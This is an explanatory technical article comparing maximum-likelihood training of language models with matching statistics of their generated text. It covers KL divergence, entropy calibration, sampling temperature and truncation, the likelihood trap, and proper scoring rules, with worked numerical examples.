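# Training on the statistics of generated text in place of likelihood

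## What does it mean to match output statistics instead of maximising likelihood?

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It gives every possible text a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Most current models build this distribution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $L$ tokens is the product of these:

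$$Q(x) = Q(x_1)\,Q(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots Q(x_L \mid x_1,\dots,x_{L-1})$$

Researchers call such models autoregressive. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the same probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers normally train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, to raise the probability it gives to text that people have written. The probability a model gives to a fixed body of text is called its likelihood, so this method is called maximum likelihood. It doesn't require the model to generate any text. To match output statistics instead, a developer has the model generate texts, measures some property of them, such as how often a certain word occurs, and adjusts the parameters until the measurement reaches a desired value, often the value for human text.

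### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Researchers measure likelihood with log loss, also called cross-entropy, which falls as likelihood rises. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual outcome. Suppose that people answer a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and call this true distribution $P$. A model $Q$ gives each answer a probability of one half. With natural logarithms, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$ nats for either answer, so the average is also 0.693 nats.

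A perfect model, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, would still have a log loss above zero: $0.8 \times 0.223 + 0.2 \times 1.609 \approx 0.500$. This remainder is the entropy of $P$, written $H(P)$. It measures the uncertainty in the answers themselves, which no model can remove. The even-odds model loses 0.193 more than that, and the excess is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of $Q$ from $P$:

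$$\text{log loss of } Q = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that the entropy of the test text is the same for every model, so the difference in log loss between two models equals the difference in their KL divergences. The model with the lower log loss therefore fits the distribution of human text more closely. Statisticians call log loss a strictly proper scoring rule because its expected value is best only at the true distribution.

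KL divergence is not symmetric. A third model that always answers "yes" gives "no" a probability of zero, so the first human "no" makes its log loss infinite, and its divergence from $P$ in the direction above is infinite too. In the other direction, $P$ is used to predict this model's answers. The log loss on each "yes" is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.223$, while a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, so the divergence is only 0.223. Testing on the model's own answers therefore penalises it only slightly for leaving out a fifth of what people say, whereas testing on human answers penalises it infinitely.

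For long texts, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the log loss per token. The even-odds model has a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin, and the perfect model has a perplexity of about 1.65. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes perplexity by summing the negative log probabilities of all test texts, dividing by the total number of tokens and then taking the exponential. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both are tested on the same texts, tokenised in the same way.

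### Summary statistics of outputs

A summary statistic is a number or vector computed from outputs, such as the share of "yes" answers. For real text, four kinds matter most here.

The simplest statistic to match is word frequency. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, the developer Rosmine (2026) trained models on human-written web documents with ordinary log loss, then counted the tokens in their output. A 14-billion-parameter model used "was" 49% more often than people did, and the capitalised "The" 90% more often. Rosmine summarises such differences as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of frequencies. KL divergence works badly here because many rare tokens appear in only one of the two samples, and these dominate the result.

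A second kind of statistic is predictability under another model. Generative perplexity is the perplexity of a model's outputs under a separate, frozen language model, typically GPT-2-large, which is old and small by current standards. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), a paper on a family of text generators, reports it because, by its account, lower values tend to go with text that people perceive as fluent. The perplexity in the previous section instead measures how well the model under test predicts human text. Human text can also be scored for generative perplexity, and Jiang and colleagues measured 15.14 under GPT-2-large for 512 passages from the web.

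Average embeddings are less easy to picture. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content or style tend to get similar vectors. The function from text to vector is the feature map, usually written $\phi$. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take the average vector of a model's continuations of a prompt and the average vector of the true continuations, and train the model to shrink the squared distance between the two:

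$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi(x)] \right\|^2$$

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a closely related measure that uses a similarity score for any two texts. It adds the average similarity between pairs of human texts to the average between pairs of model texts, then subtracts twice the average between a human text and a model text. If the two collections come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. A model that writes the same thing over and over makes the second average large, because that average compares the model's outputs with one another.

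The last kind is a score from a judge, which may be a person but is often a language model. Rosmine gave a judge model a prompt with two completions, one written by a human and one generated, in random order, and recorded how often the judge preferred the generated one.

### Matching an average and maximising a score

A developer can use such a statistic in two ways. Statistic matching trains the model until the statistic's average over the model's outputs equals its average over human text. Score maximisation trains the model to make the score of each output as high as possible, with no human average as the target.

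The yes-or-no question shows how differently a model can behave when it matches the average score of human answers and when it maximises the score. Let the score of an answer be its log probability under $P$, the distribution of human answers. Human answers score $-0.500$ on average. A model that matches this average has to answer "yes" exactly 80% of the time, since any other share gives a different average. A model that maximises the score answers "yes" every time and averages $-0.223$, which is higher than the human average.

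Matching looks flawless here only because there are two outcomes, so one number determines the whole distribution. With real text, a program can match some statistics and still get the distribution wrong. For example, a program that drew words at random from a table of human word frequencies would match those frequencies but write gibberish. How useful a match is depends on what the chosen statistics don't determine.

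A judge model's win rate can be used for matching or for maximising. Rosmine uses it for matching and treats 50% as the best possible result, because a judge that cannot tell generated text from human text should pick each half the time. A developer who wanted to maximise the win rate would aim for the judge to prefer the model's text in every comparison, which would require text that differs from human text in whatever way the judge favours.

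Maximisation is the more familiar of the two in current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first version of ChatGPT, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences and then optimise the language model to earn a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts this with training on example texts, which updates the model token by token towards a specific response, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and gives the model information about which are better.

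### Goodhart's law and proxy objectives

The usual warning against optimising a measurement comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer inflation through the money supply. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the definition whose past relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets, according to a first-person account, apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, that Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces.

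In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia credits the paper with the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart has described the line as a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

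Researchers in machine learning use the term proxy objective for a measure that developers optimise in place of the goal they have in mind. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nearly every training objective is a proxy, because people can rarely express what they want from a system in exact mathematical form. Lambert calls the reward in learning from human feedback "at best a proxy objective", and gives this as the reason developers have to restrain the optimisation. Log loss is also a proxy when the goal is text that somebody would want to read, although it is a very good measure of how well a model fits the distribution of human text.

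The parallel with central banking is loose in one respect. Banks and their customers changed their behaviour when the rules changed. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, applied the law to prediction algorithms and also modelled people, who alter their data at a cost once an algorithm is in use. Training a language model on a text score doesn't require anyone to react this way. The optimisation procedure moves the parameters in whatever direction raises the score, and some of those directions make the text worse. The law does not always hold, however. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, describe attempts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps the real goal from cases where it does harm. There are also several kinds of harm.

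### Why anyone measures outputs

Despite these hazards and the clean interpretation of log loss, one reason to measure outputs is that nobody can compute the likelihood for some models. Diffusion language models are the main example in text. Such a model starts with a sequence of noise or blanks and refines many positions at once, over a series of steps. The same finished text can arise by many routes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those routes. Franca and Tong note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps, which makes the exact sum infeasible to compute.

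Researchers can often compute only an upper bound on the log loss, which makes models hard to compare. As Jiang and colleagues explain, a smaller bound may come from a better model or from a tighter calculation. Changing one setting of the calculation can improve the reported perplexity of an unchanged model. If a diffusion model's bound is below an autoregressive model's exact log loss, the diffusion model fits the text better, provided the calculation is accurate. If the bound is above that loss, either model could be the better fit. Both kinds of model can generate text, so researchers compare that instead.

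The other reason, which applies to every model, is that users see only the outputs, and these depend on how a program draws the tokens as well as on the model's probabilities. One common setting is the temperature. At 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, and lower values favour the likelier tokens. Rosmine sampled from a fine-tuned model at several temperatures. At 1.0, 36% of its texts contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of the human texts. At 0.7 the figure fell to 1%, but 53% of the texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of the human texts. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model, so a log loss computed from its unadjusted probabilities would be the same at both settings and could not predict these differences.

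The choice between likelihood and output statistics therefore involves three separate quantities. Likelihood is the probability a model gives to human text it has not seen. Agreement with chosen statistics is how closely certain averages over the model's outputs match the same averages over human text. Judged quality is how good readers find the outputs, or how well they do at a task. None of the three implies another, because likelihood depends on the probabilities of human texts, agreement on a few averages over the model's texts, and judged quality on each text the model writes. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed for image models that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent.

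## Why does good likelihood not guarantee good generated text?

A low log loss guarantees little about the quality of text sampled from the model. Theis and colleagues show this with a short algebraic argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre.

### The mixture argument

Take a good language model $G$ and a program $N$ that prints random tokens. A third model, $Q$, picks one of them before each text: $G$ with probability 0.01 and $N$ with probability 0.99. Its probability for any text $x$ is

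$$Q(x) = 0.01\,G(x) + 0.99\,N(x) \;\ge\; 0.01\,G(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on the loss:

$$-\ln Q(x) \;\le\; -\ln G(x) + \ln 100$$

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats per text below the good model's, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.005 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.05. Yet 99 of every 100 texts the mixture generates are gibberish. Even if the good model generated only one text in a million, the gap would be at most 13.8 nats, or 0.014 per token. Theis and colleagues note that competing models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats.

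It is even easier to build a model that generates good text but has poor likelihood. A program that stores a million human documents and prints one at random produces text as good as human writing. But it assigns zero probability to every document outside its store, so its log loss on new human text is infinite.

The two constructions can be combined by having the 99% part of the mixture copy stored documents instead of printing noise. The log loss is still within 4.61 nats of the good model's, but almost every sample is now text that a person wrote. Two models can therefore have nearly the same log loss while one produces mostly gibberish and the other mostly human-written text.

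Nobody trains such mixtures on purpose, and the argument shows only that a model can have good log loss and still generate bad text. Whether ordinary training produces bad samples depends on which errors a model makes when it can't fit human text exactly.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Log loss penalises errors through $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is an average over human texts. The opposite direction is an average over the model's texts:

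$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\ln P(x)] - H(Q)$$

The first term is large when the model writes things that people would hardly ever write. Subtracting the entropy $H(Q)$ rewards variety.

Suppose a model outputs one particular string of gibberish 10% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do, and that people produce that string with probability $e^{-1000}$. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text and $Q$ the model's distribution. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 100 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which maximum likelihood minimizes, is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ nats for a whole text, so training barely penalizes the gibberish.

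The choice between the two directions matters only when a model can't fit human text perfectly. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, considers the case where $P$ has several separate peaks, or modes, and the model can represent only one. Maximum likelihood stretches that peak to cover all of them, which puts probability on the empty regions in between. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ fits the peak to the largest mode and leaves out the others. If a corpus contained recipes and contracts, and the model were too crude to keep them apart, maximum likelihood would give a model that covers both but sometimes writes a contract with baking instructions in it. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would give a model that writes only recipes.

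Huszár argues that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ better describes how people judge whether samples seem natural. He assumes that people rate a text higher the more probable they find it, and that their expectations match $P$. The ratings described below cast doubt on the first assumption. Developers also can't minimise this divergence directly, because it requires the human probability of every text the model writes, which nobody knows.

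Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, trained models on a weighted sum of ordinary log loss and a rough approximation of its reversed version, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\ln P(x)]$. The approximation gives extra weight to human tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three kinds of English text, and human raters preferred plain samples from these models to those from models trained by maximum likelihood. However, the two kinds of model produced similar text once the researchers had carefully tuned a sampling method that removes unlikely tokens. Changing the sampling method, which takes little compute, thus brought much the same gain as changing the training objective.

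### How errors accumulate

In an autoregressive model, small errors also compound. During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix that a person wrote, but when it generates text, the prefix contains its own tokens. Huszár writes that once a model has generated an unlikely prefix, it tends to continue with a seemingly random string of symbols.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. A model writes exactly as people do, except that at each of $T$ tokens it has a $1/T$ chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. If $T$ is 1,000, a human text gets at least $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ of its true probability, so the log loss rises by at most about one nat per text, or 0.001 per token. But when the model generates 1,000-token texts, about 63% of them switch to random words, and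 about 37% of all the tokens are random. The fault is easy to miss in short samples because the opening sentences are usually fine.

They also prove a general bound on the gap between a model's log loss and the entropy of its own output. If the model's KL divergence from human text is $\varepsilon$ per token, the gap for texts of $T$ tokens is at most about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon T}$ times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this bound is larger than any gap that could occur.

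Real models of the time had a milder version of the fault. Braverman and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on human test text with the exponential of its entropy per token on text it had generated. For GPT-2, these were 23.7 and 61.2, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 24 equally likely words on human text and about 61 on its own. The smallest gap among the four models they tested was between 28.1 on human text and 34.7 on generated text. Entropy started near the human-text value and rose as the models generated more text.

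### Entropy calibration

The obvious hope is that larger models have less of this problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested it. They call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\ln Q(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\ln Q(x)]$$

Entropy calibration compares the average negative log probability that a model assigns to its own texts with the average it assigns to human texts. It is therefore a case of statistic matching in which the statistic comes from the model itself. The two averages are equal for a perfect model, and the calibration error is the difference between them.

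Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive or copied. Cao and colleagues show samples of Qwen2.5-14B continuing Wikipedia articles. An excerpt with an entropy of 0.07 nats per token is an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*, and one at 0.5 is a numbered list of tropical storms. Excerpts near 2.5 read like ordinary prose, though they are not always accurate. At 7.6, the text is only symbols and scraps of web code.

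To predict how the error depends on the amount of training data, they analyse a deliberately simple model. Its training consists of counting $m$ tokens from a vocabulary in which the $i$-th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. Word frequencies in human text roughly follow such a power law, with $\alpha$ close to 1. The model then generates text by sampling from the tokens it has counted. If it ever produces a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy. The chance of derailing at each step equals the share of such one-off tokens in the training data. For large $m$, this chance is proportional to

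$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

The excess entropy is proportional to the same chance and grows with the position in the text. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the error scales as the amount of data to the power $-1/3$, so ten times as much data roughly halves the error. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and extra data barely helps, because a larger sample keeps adding new tokens that occur only once.

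Cao and colleagues then measured 19 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They continued 128-token passages of human text for up to 1,024 tokens. The passages came from three datasets, with 5,000 examples from each: WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), WritingPrompts (stories from a Reddit forum) and CodeContests (solutions to programming problems).

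On human text, the models' log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own text rose. For articles and stories, this entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but for code it rose more slowly in larger models. The table compares the predicted exponents with those that Cao and colleagues fitted to calibration error as a function of model size. A more negative exponent means faster improvement.

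| Dataset | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted: Llama 2, Pythia | Fitted: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Overall, they put the exponent at about −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. Even at an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as much data. At −0.3, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

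The agreement with the theory is suggestive, but three datasets are too few to establish a law. The theory concerns the amount of data, while the experiment varies model size, on the assumption that the two grow together. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, for which a power law with $\alpha$ below 1 doesn't give valid probabilities, so its prediction for WikiText is questionable. The newer families improve faster with size. Cao and colleagues guess that this is due to a late training stage on cleaner and less varied data, but only Pythia's developers have published their training details. All four families are also weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

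Short outputs look much better. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, had models write a human speaker's next turn in a conversation. Base models were about as uncertain on their own turns as on the turns people had written. On three collections of conversations, the base models also scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of texts overlap in an embedding space on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the earlier results, since entropy starts out close to log loss and a single turn leaves little room for drift. How the information in a text changes with its length "remains poorly understood", according to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026).

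### Temperature, truncation and instruction tuning

Chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though large models drift, partly because developers rarely sample from the raw probabilities. They lower the temperature or truncate the distribution. Truncation removes unlikely tokens at every step, which makes it harder for one strange token to derail the text. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

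Truncation rules also remove tokens that people do write. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in human text fall outside the set that a rule keeps. If each token independently had this 5% chance, a human passage of 100 tokens would have only a $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$ chance of containing no excluded tokens. The truncated model gives zero probability to any passage that contains one, so its log loss on human text is infinite.

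Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that lower settings reduced entropy but raised log loss. The calibration error reached zero at a similar temperature for small and large models. This may explain why developers use similar truncation settings for both, even though the larger models are better.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, also reduced entropy and increased log loss, and the largest Qwen2.5 models ended up with too little entropy. In Llama 3, however, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, and Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer's configuration. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern of low entropy and high log loss in conversations, where instruction-tuned models had very low perplexity on their own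 turns and much higher perplexity on human ones. These models also scored well below the base models on MAUVE.

Whether it is worth trading diversity for quality depends on how much variety a task needs. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, compared sampling methods at equal levels of entropy, using over 38,000 human ratings of almost 10,000 GPT-2 samples. When they put a high value on diversity, temperature, top-k and top-p sampling performed about equally well. When quality mattered more, top-p did best.

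### The likelihood trap

The most probable text is usually terrible, even if removing improbable tokens improves text. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences with a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

One of their prompts described a company's phone menu and broke off mid-sentence. A continuation with a log probability of −229 was a jumble of names and symbols, one at −86 was a sensible remark about the company, and one at −23 repeated the prompt. The region beyond the turning point contained less than 0.5% of the model's random samples, so plain sampling seldom reaches it, but methods that search for the most probable text go directly to it.

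A later explanation starts from the fact that the most probable outcome of a random process is often unlike its ordinary outcomes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the likeliest sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.08%. Any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails is about 160 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and their combined probability is 19%. Someone who saw 20 heads would doubt that the coin lands heads only 70% of the time, even though no other sequence is more likely.

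By the same logic, ordinary human text should be about as improbable as the average text, not as probable as possible. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human when its negative log probability is close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. They tested this on stories and news summaries, with five annotators per text. Human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have far less information. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than the rest.

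This is a correlation, and several of the generation methods in the comparison search for probable text, so we should expect many of the bad examples to be too predictable. Still, it is evidence against using probability as a measure of quality, as Huszár assumed human judges do. It also means that a text's log probability should be moderate, so maximising it is a mistake.

### Correcting entropy without raising log loss

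Temperature and truncation lower entropy at the cost of log loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that this cost is avoidable in principle. Their correction applies a temperature to the probability of the whole text:

$$Q_\alpha(x) \propto Q(x)^{1+\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is an adjustable number, unrelated to the power law above. A developer would choose the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on human text. This loss can't be higher than the original model's, because $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model. At the best $\alpha$, the slope of the log loss with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. The slope is proportional to the difference between the average of $\ln Q(x)$ over human texts and its average over the corrected model's texts, so the two averages are equal, which makes the corrected model entropy calibrated.

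Applying a temperature to whole texts requires a sum over every possible text, so that the probabilities can be scaled to add up to 1. Ordinary temperature avoids this sum by treating each token separately, but it produces a different distribution. In an example from Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 squares these four numbers and rescales them, which raises the probability of A to 0.576. A token-by-token temperature always leaves it at 0.5, because the calculation for the first token ignores what follows.

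Cao and colleagues prove that a correction can account for future text without computing the infeasible sum. Their procedure multiplies each candidate token's log probability by $1+\alpha_t$, then subtracts $\alpha_t$ times the predicted entropy of the text that would follow it. A positive $\alpha_t$ makes tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy text less likely. The procedure starts at the last position, picks the $\alpha_t$ that minimises log loss there, fits a predictor of future entropy, and moves back one position at a time.

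The proof assumes a black box: an efficient algorithm that can learn to predict future entropy from examples, with an average error of at most $\delta$ on new human prefixes. If each $\alpha_t$ also brings the slope of the log loss to within $\varepsilon$ of zero, then over $T$ tokens the total calibration error is at most

$$2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$$

and the log loss is no higher than the original model's. The assumption is plausible, since neural networks are good at this sort of prediction, but Cao and colleagues did not test it. Their procedure is also hopelessly expensive. It needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, which for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens means 50 million predictors. The theorem shows that no law forces developers to trade variety for stability.

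A calibrated entropy would not guarantee good text either. Entropy is an average, so a model could reach the right value by writing repetitive text half the time and gibberish the other half. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues sampled with whole-text temperature by generating many texts and rejecting most of them. They also discarded texts beyond the turning point of the likelihood trap, but the method still did worse than ordinary token-by-token sampling. However, they used temperature to raise quality rather than choosing it to minimise log loss.

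Ahmed and Singh have since built a practical method related to these corrections, which adjusts each token's probability according to the entropy of the next few tokens. They found that the usual truncation methods left entropy off target even after tuning, while theirs followed the target closely. On story prompts, a judge model preferred its output to that of a standard truncation method in 58% of comparisons, against 54% for top-k, and its stories were more varied. It solved 85% of a sample of school-level maths problems, compared with 79% for always taking the most likely token. The method's guarantee covers only one model-written token after a human prefix, so it does not rule out drift over a long text.

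### What log loss still measures

Log loss is still the standard measure of coverage, meaning how much of human text a model can produce. To have a low log loss, a model must give reasonable probability to everything people write, including rare topics and unusual phrasings. Following earlier work, Cao and colleagues even define a model's diversity as its log loss on human documents, with lower loss meaning more diversity.

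Samples are a poor test of coverage. Theis and colleagues point out that a model might generate only a small fraction of all plausible images without people noticing, because they can inspect so few samples. The same is true of text. The program that prints stored documents would impress any reader, and only its log loss on new documents would show how little it covers.

The mixture that prints noise 99% of the time is also less useless than it looks. Given some human text $x$ to continue, the weight of the good model in its predictions is

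$$\frac{0.01\,G(x)}{0.01\,G(x) + 0.99\,N(x)}$$

Suppose the good model has a loss of 3 nats per token on human text, and the noise program, which picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens, has a loss of 10.8 nats. After one human token, the mixture's weight on the good model rises from 1% to about 96%, and after two it exceeds 99.99%. Given a prompt of any length, the mixture therefore writes almost as well as the good model. Theis and colleagues make the same point about classifying images and filling in missing pixels.

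A model that derails at random can still do so when given a prompt, so low log loss does not guarantee good long texts. But developers can often detect and discard bad outputs, whereas no sampling method can recover kinds of text that a model has stopped producing. Cao and colleagues note that variety is especially important when a system combines many sampled answers to a hard question, or when developers use a model's output as training data.

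## When does matching statistics recover the true distribution?

Unlike minimising log loss, matching a set of averages recovers the true distribution only if no other distribution has the same averages. Common averages such as word frequencies don't meet this condition, as a language with four possible texts shows.

### Hot tea and iced coffee

Suppose people write only "hot tea" and "iced coffee", each half the time. A model writes each of these with probability $a/2$, and each of the wrong combinations, "hot coffee" and "iced tea", with probability $(1-a)/2$. Then $a$ is the share of the model's outputs that a person could have written.

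The word "hot" occurs in "hot tea" and "hot coffee", so its frequency is $a/2 + (1-a)/2 = 1/2$. The same sum gives 1/2 for each of the other three words. The model's word frequencies therefore match those of human text for every $a$ from 0 to 1, so comparing only word frequencies would not reveal an error even at $a = 0$, where every output is wrong.

Log loss on human text is $-\ln(a/2)$, which does depend on $a$. It is 0.693, the entropy of human text, at $a = 1$, and 1.386 at $a = 1/2$, where the model chooses the two words independently. It grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0.

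A developer could fix the matching by adding a statistic for the word pair, such as the share of outputs that are exactly "hot tea". That share is one half for people and $a/2$ for the model, so the two agree only when $a = 1$.

With longer texts, matching pairs is not enough either. Suppose people write "hot tea please", "iced coffee please", "hot coffee now" and "iced tea now", each a quarter of the time. A model writes the other four combinations, such as "hot tea now" and "iced tea please", equally often. In both cases, every word occurs in half of the texts, and every pair of words from different positions occurs in a quarter of them. The model therefore matches all word and pair frequencies without ever writing a text that a person would write.

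### Counting the free dimensions

A distribution over $n$ possible texts consists of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1, so $n-1$ of them can vary freely. The average of a statistic $f$ under the model's distribution $Q$ is $\sum_x Q(x) f(x)$. Matching it to a human average adds one linear equation, which removes at most one dimension. Matching $k$ averages therefore leaves at least $n-1-k$ dimensions in which the model can differ from human text.

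A distribution over the four two-word texts has three free parameters. The frequencies of "hot" and "tea" fix two of them (those of "iced" and "coffee" follow), and the frequency of "hot" and "tea" together fixes the third, $a$. A distribution over the eight three-word texts has seven free parameters, and the three word frequencies and three pair frequencies fix only six, leaving one free.

Fewer averages can be enough when some texts have zero probability in human writing. Probabilities can't be negative, so if several of them add up to zero, each must be zero. If a developer required "hot coffee" and "iced tea" together to make up 0% of outputs, neither could occur. The frequency of "hot" would then determine the remaining probabilities, so the developer would need two averages instead of three.

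Real text has far too many dimensions for such exceptions to help much. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and that users often generate 250 tokens at a time. That allows about $10^{1277}$ different texts, and a distribution over them has about as many dimensions. Matching an average embedding with a few thousand components removes only a few thousand of those.

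The same problem arises inside some text generators. Continuous language flows are related to the diffusion models described earlier. In these flows, a network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, then averages the tokens' embedding vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, point out that different probabilities can give the same average once the vocabulary has more than $d+1$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of components in each vector. Suppose four tokens have embeddings at the north, south, east and west points of a circle. A prediction that splits its probability evenly between north and south averages to the centre, and so does one that splits it evenly between east and west. A loss computed from the averaged vector is therefore the same for both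 predictions. Jiang, Zang and Yu instead computed a loss from the probabilities themselves, and their models reached a lower generative perplexity than models trained on the averaged vectors.

The counting argument proves that wrong solutions exist, but not that training will find them. If a model already writes "hot tea" and "iced coffee" 99% of the time and uses "hot" slightly too often, a small adjustment will probably leave $a$ close to 0.99, although matching the statistics doesn't require it to stay there.

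### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

Statisticians have a precise vocabulary for this difference. A scoring rule gives a model $Q$ a penalty $S(Q, x)$ when the real outcome is $x$. If outcomes come from the distribution $P$, the expected penalty is

$$S(Q, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[S(Q, x)]$$

The rule is proper if $S(P,P) \le S(Q,P)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, so no model can score better than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $Q = P$. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not manipulate.

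Matching averages fits this framework. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of chosen statistics for a text, and let the penalty be the squared distance between it and the model's average:

$$S(Q,x) = \left\|\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]\right\|^2$$

The expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$S(Q,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left\|\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_P[\phi]\right\|^2 + \left\|\mathbb{E}_P[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]\right\|^2$$

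The model does not affect the spread of human texts around their average. The remaining part is zero whenever the two averages agree. The true distribution therefore attains the minimum, which makes the rule proper, but so does every other distribution with the same averages. In the tea example, let $\phi$ record whether a text contains "hot" and whether it contains "tea". The model's average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, "hot tea" is $(1,1)$ and "iced coffee" is $(0,0)$. The penalty is 0.5 for either text, whatever the value of $a$.

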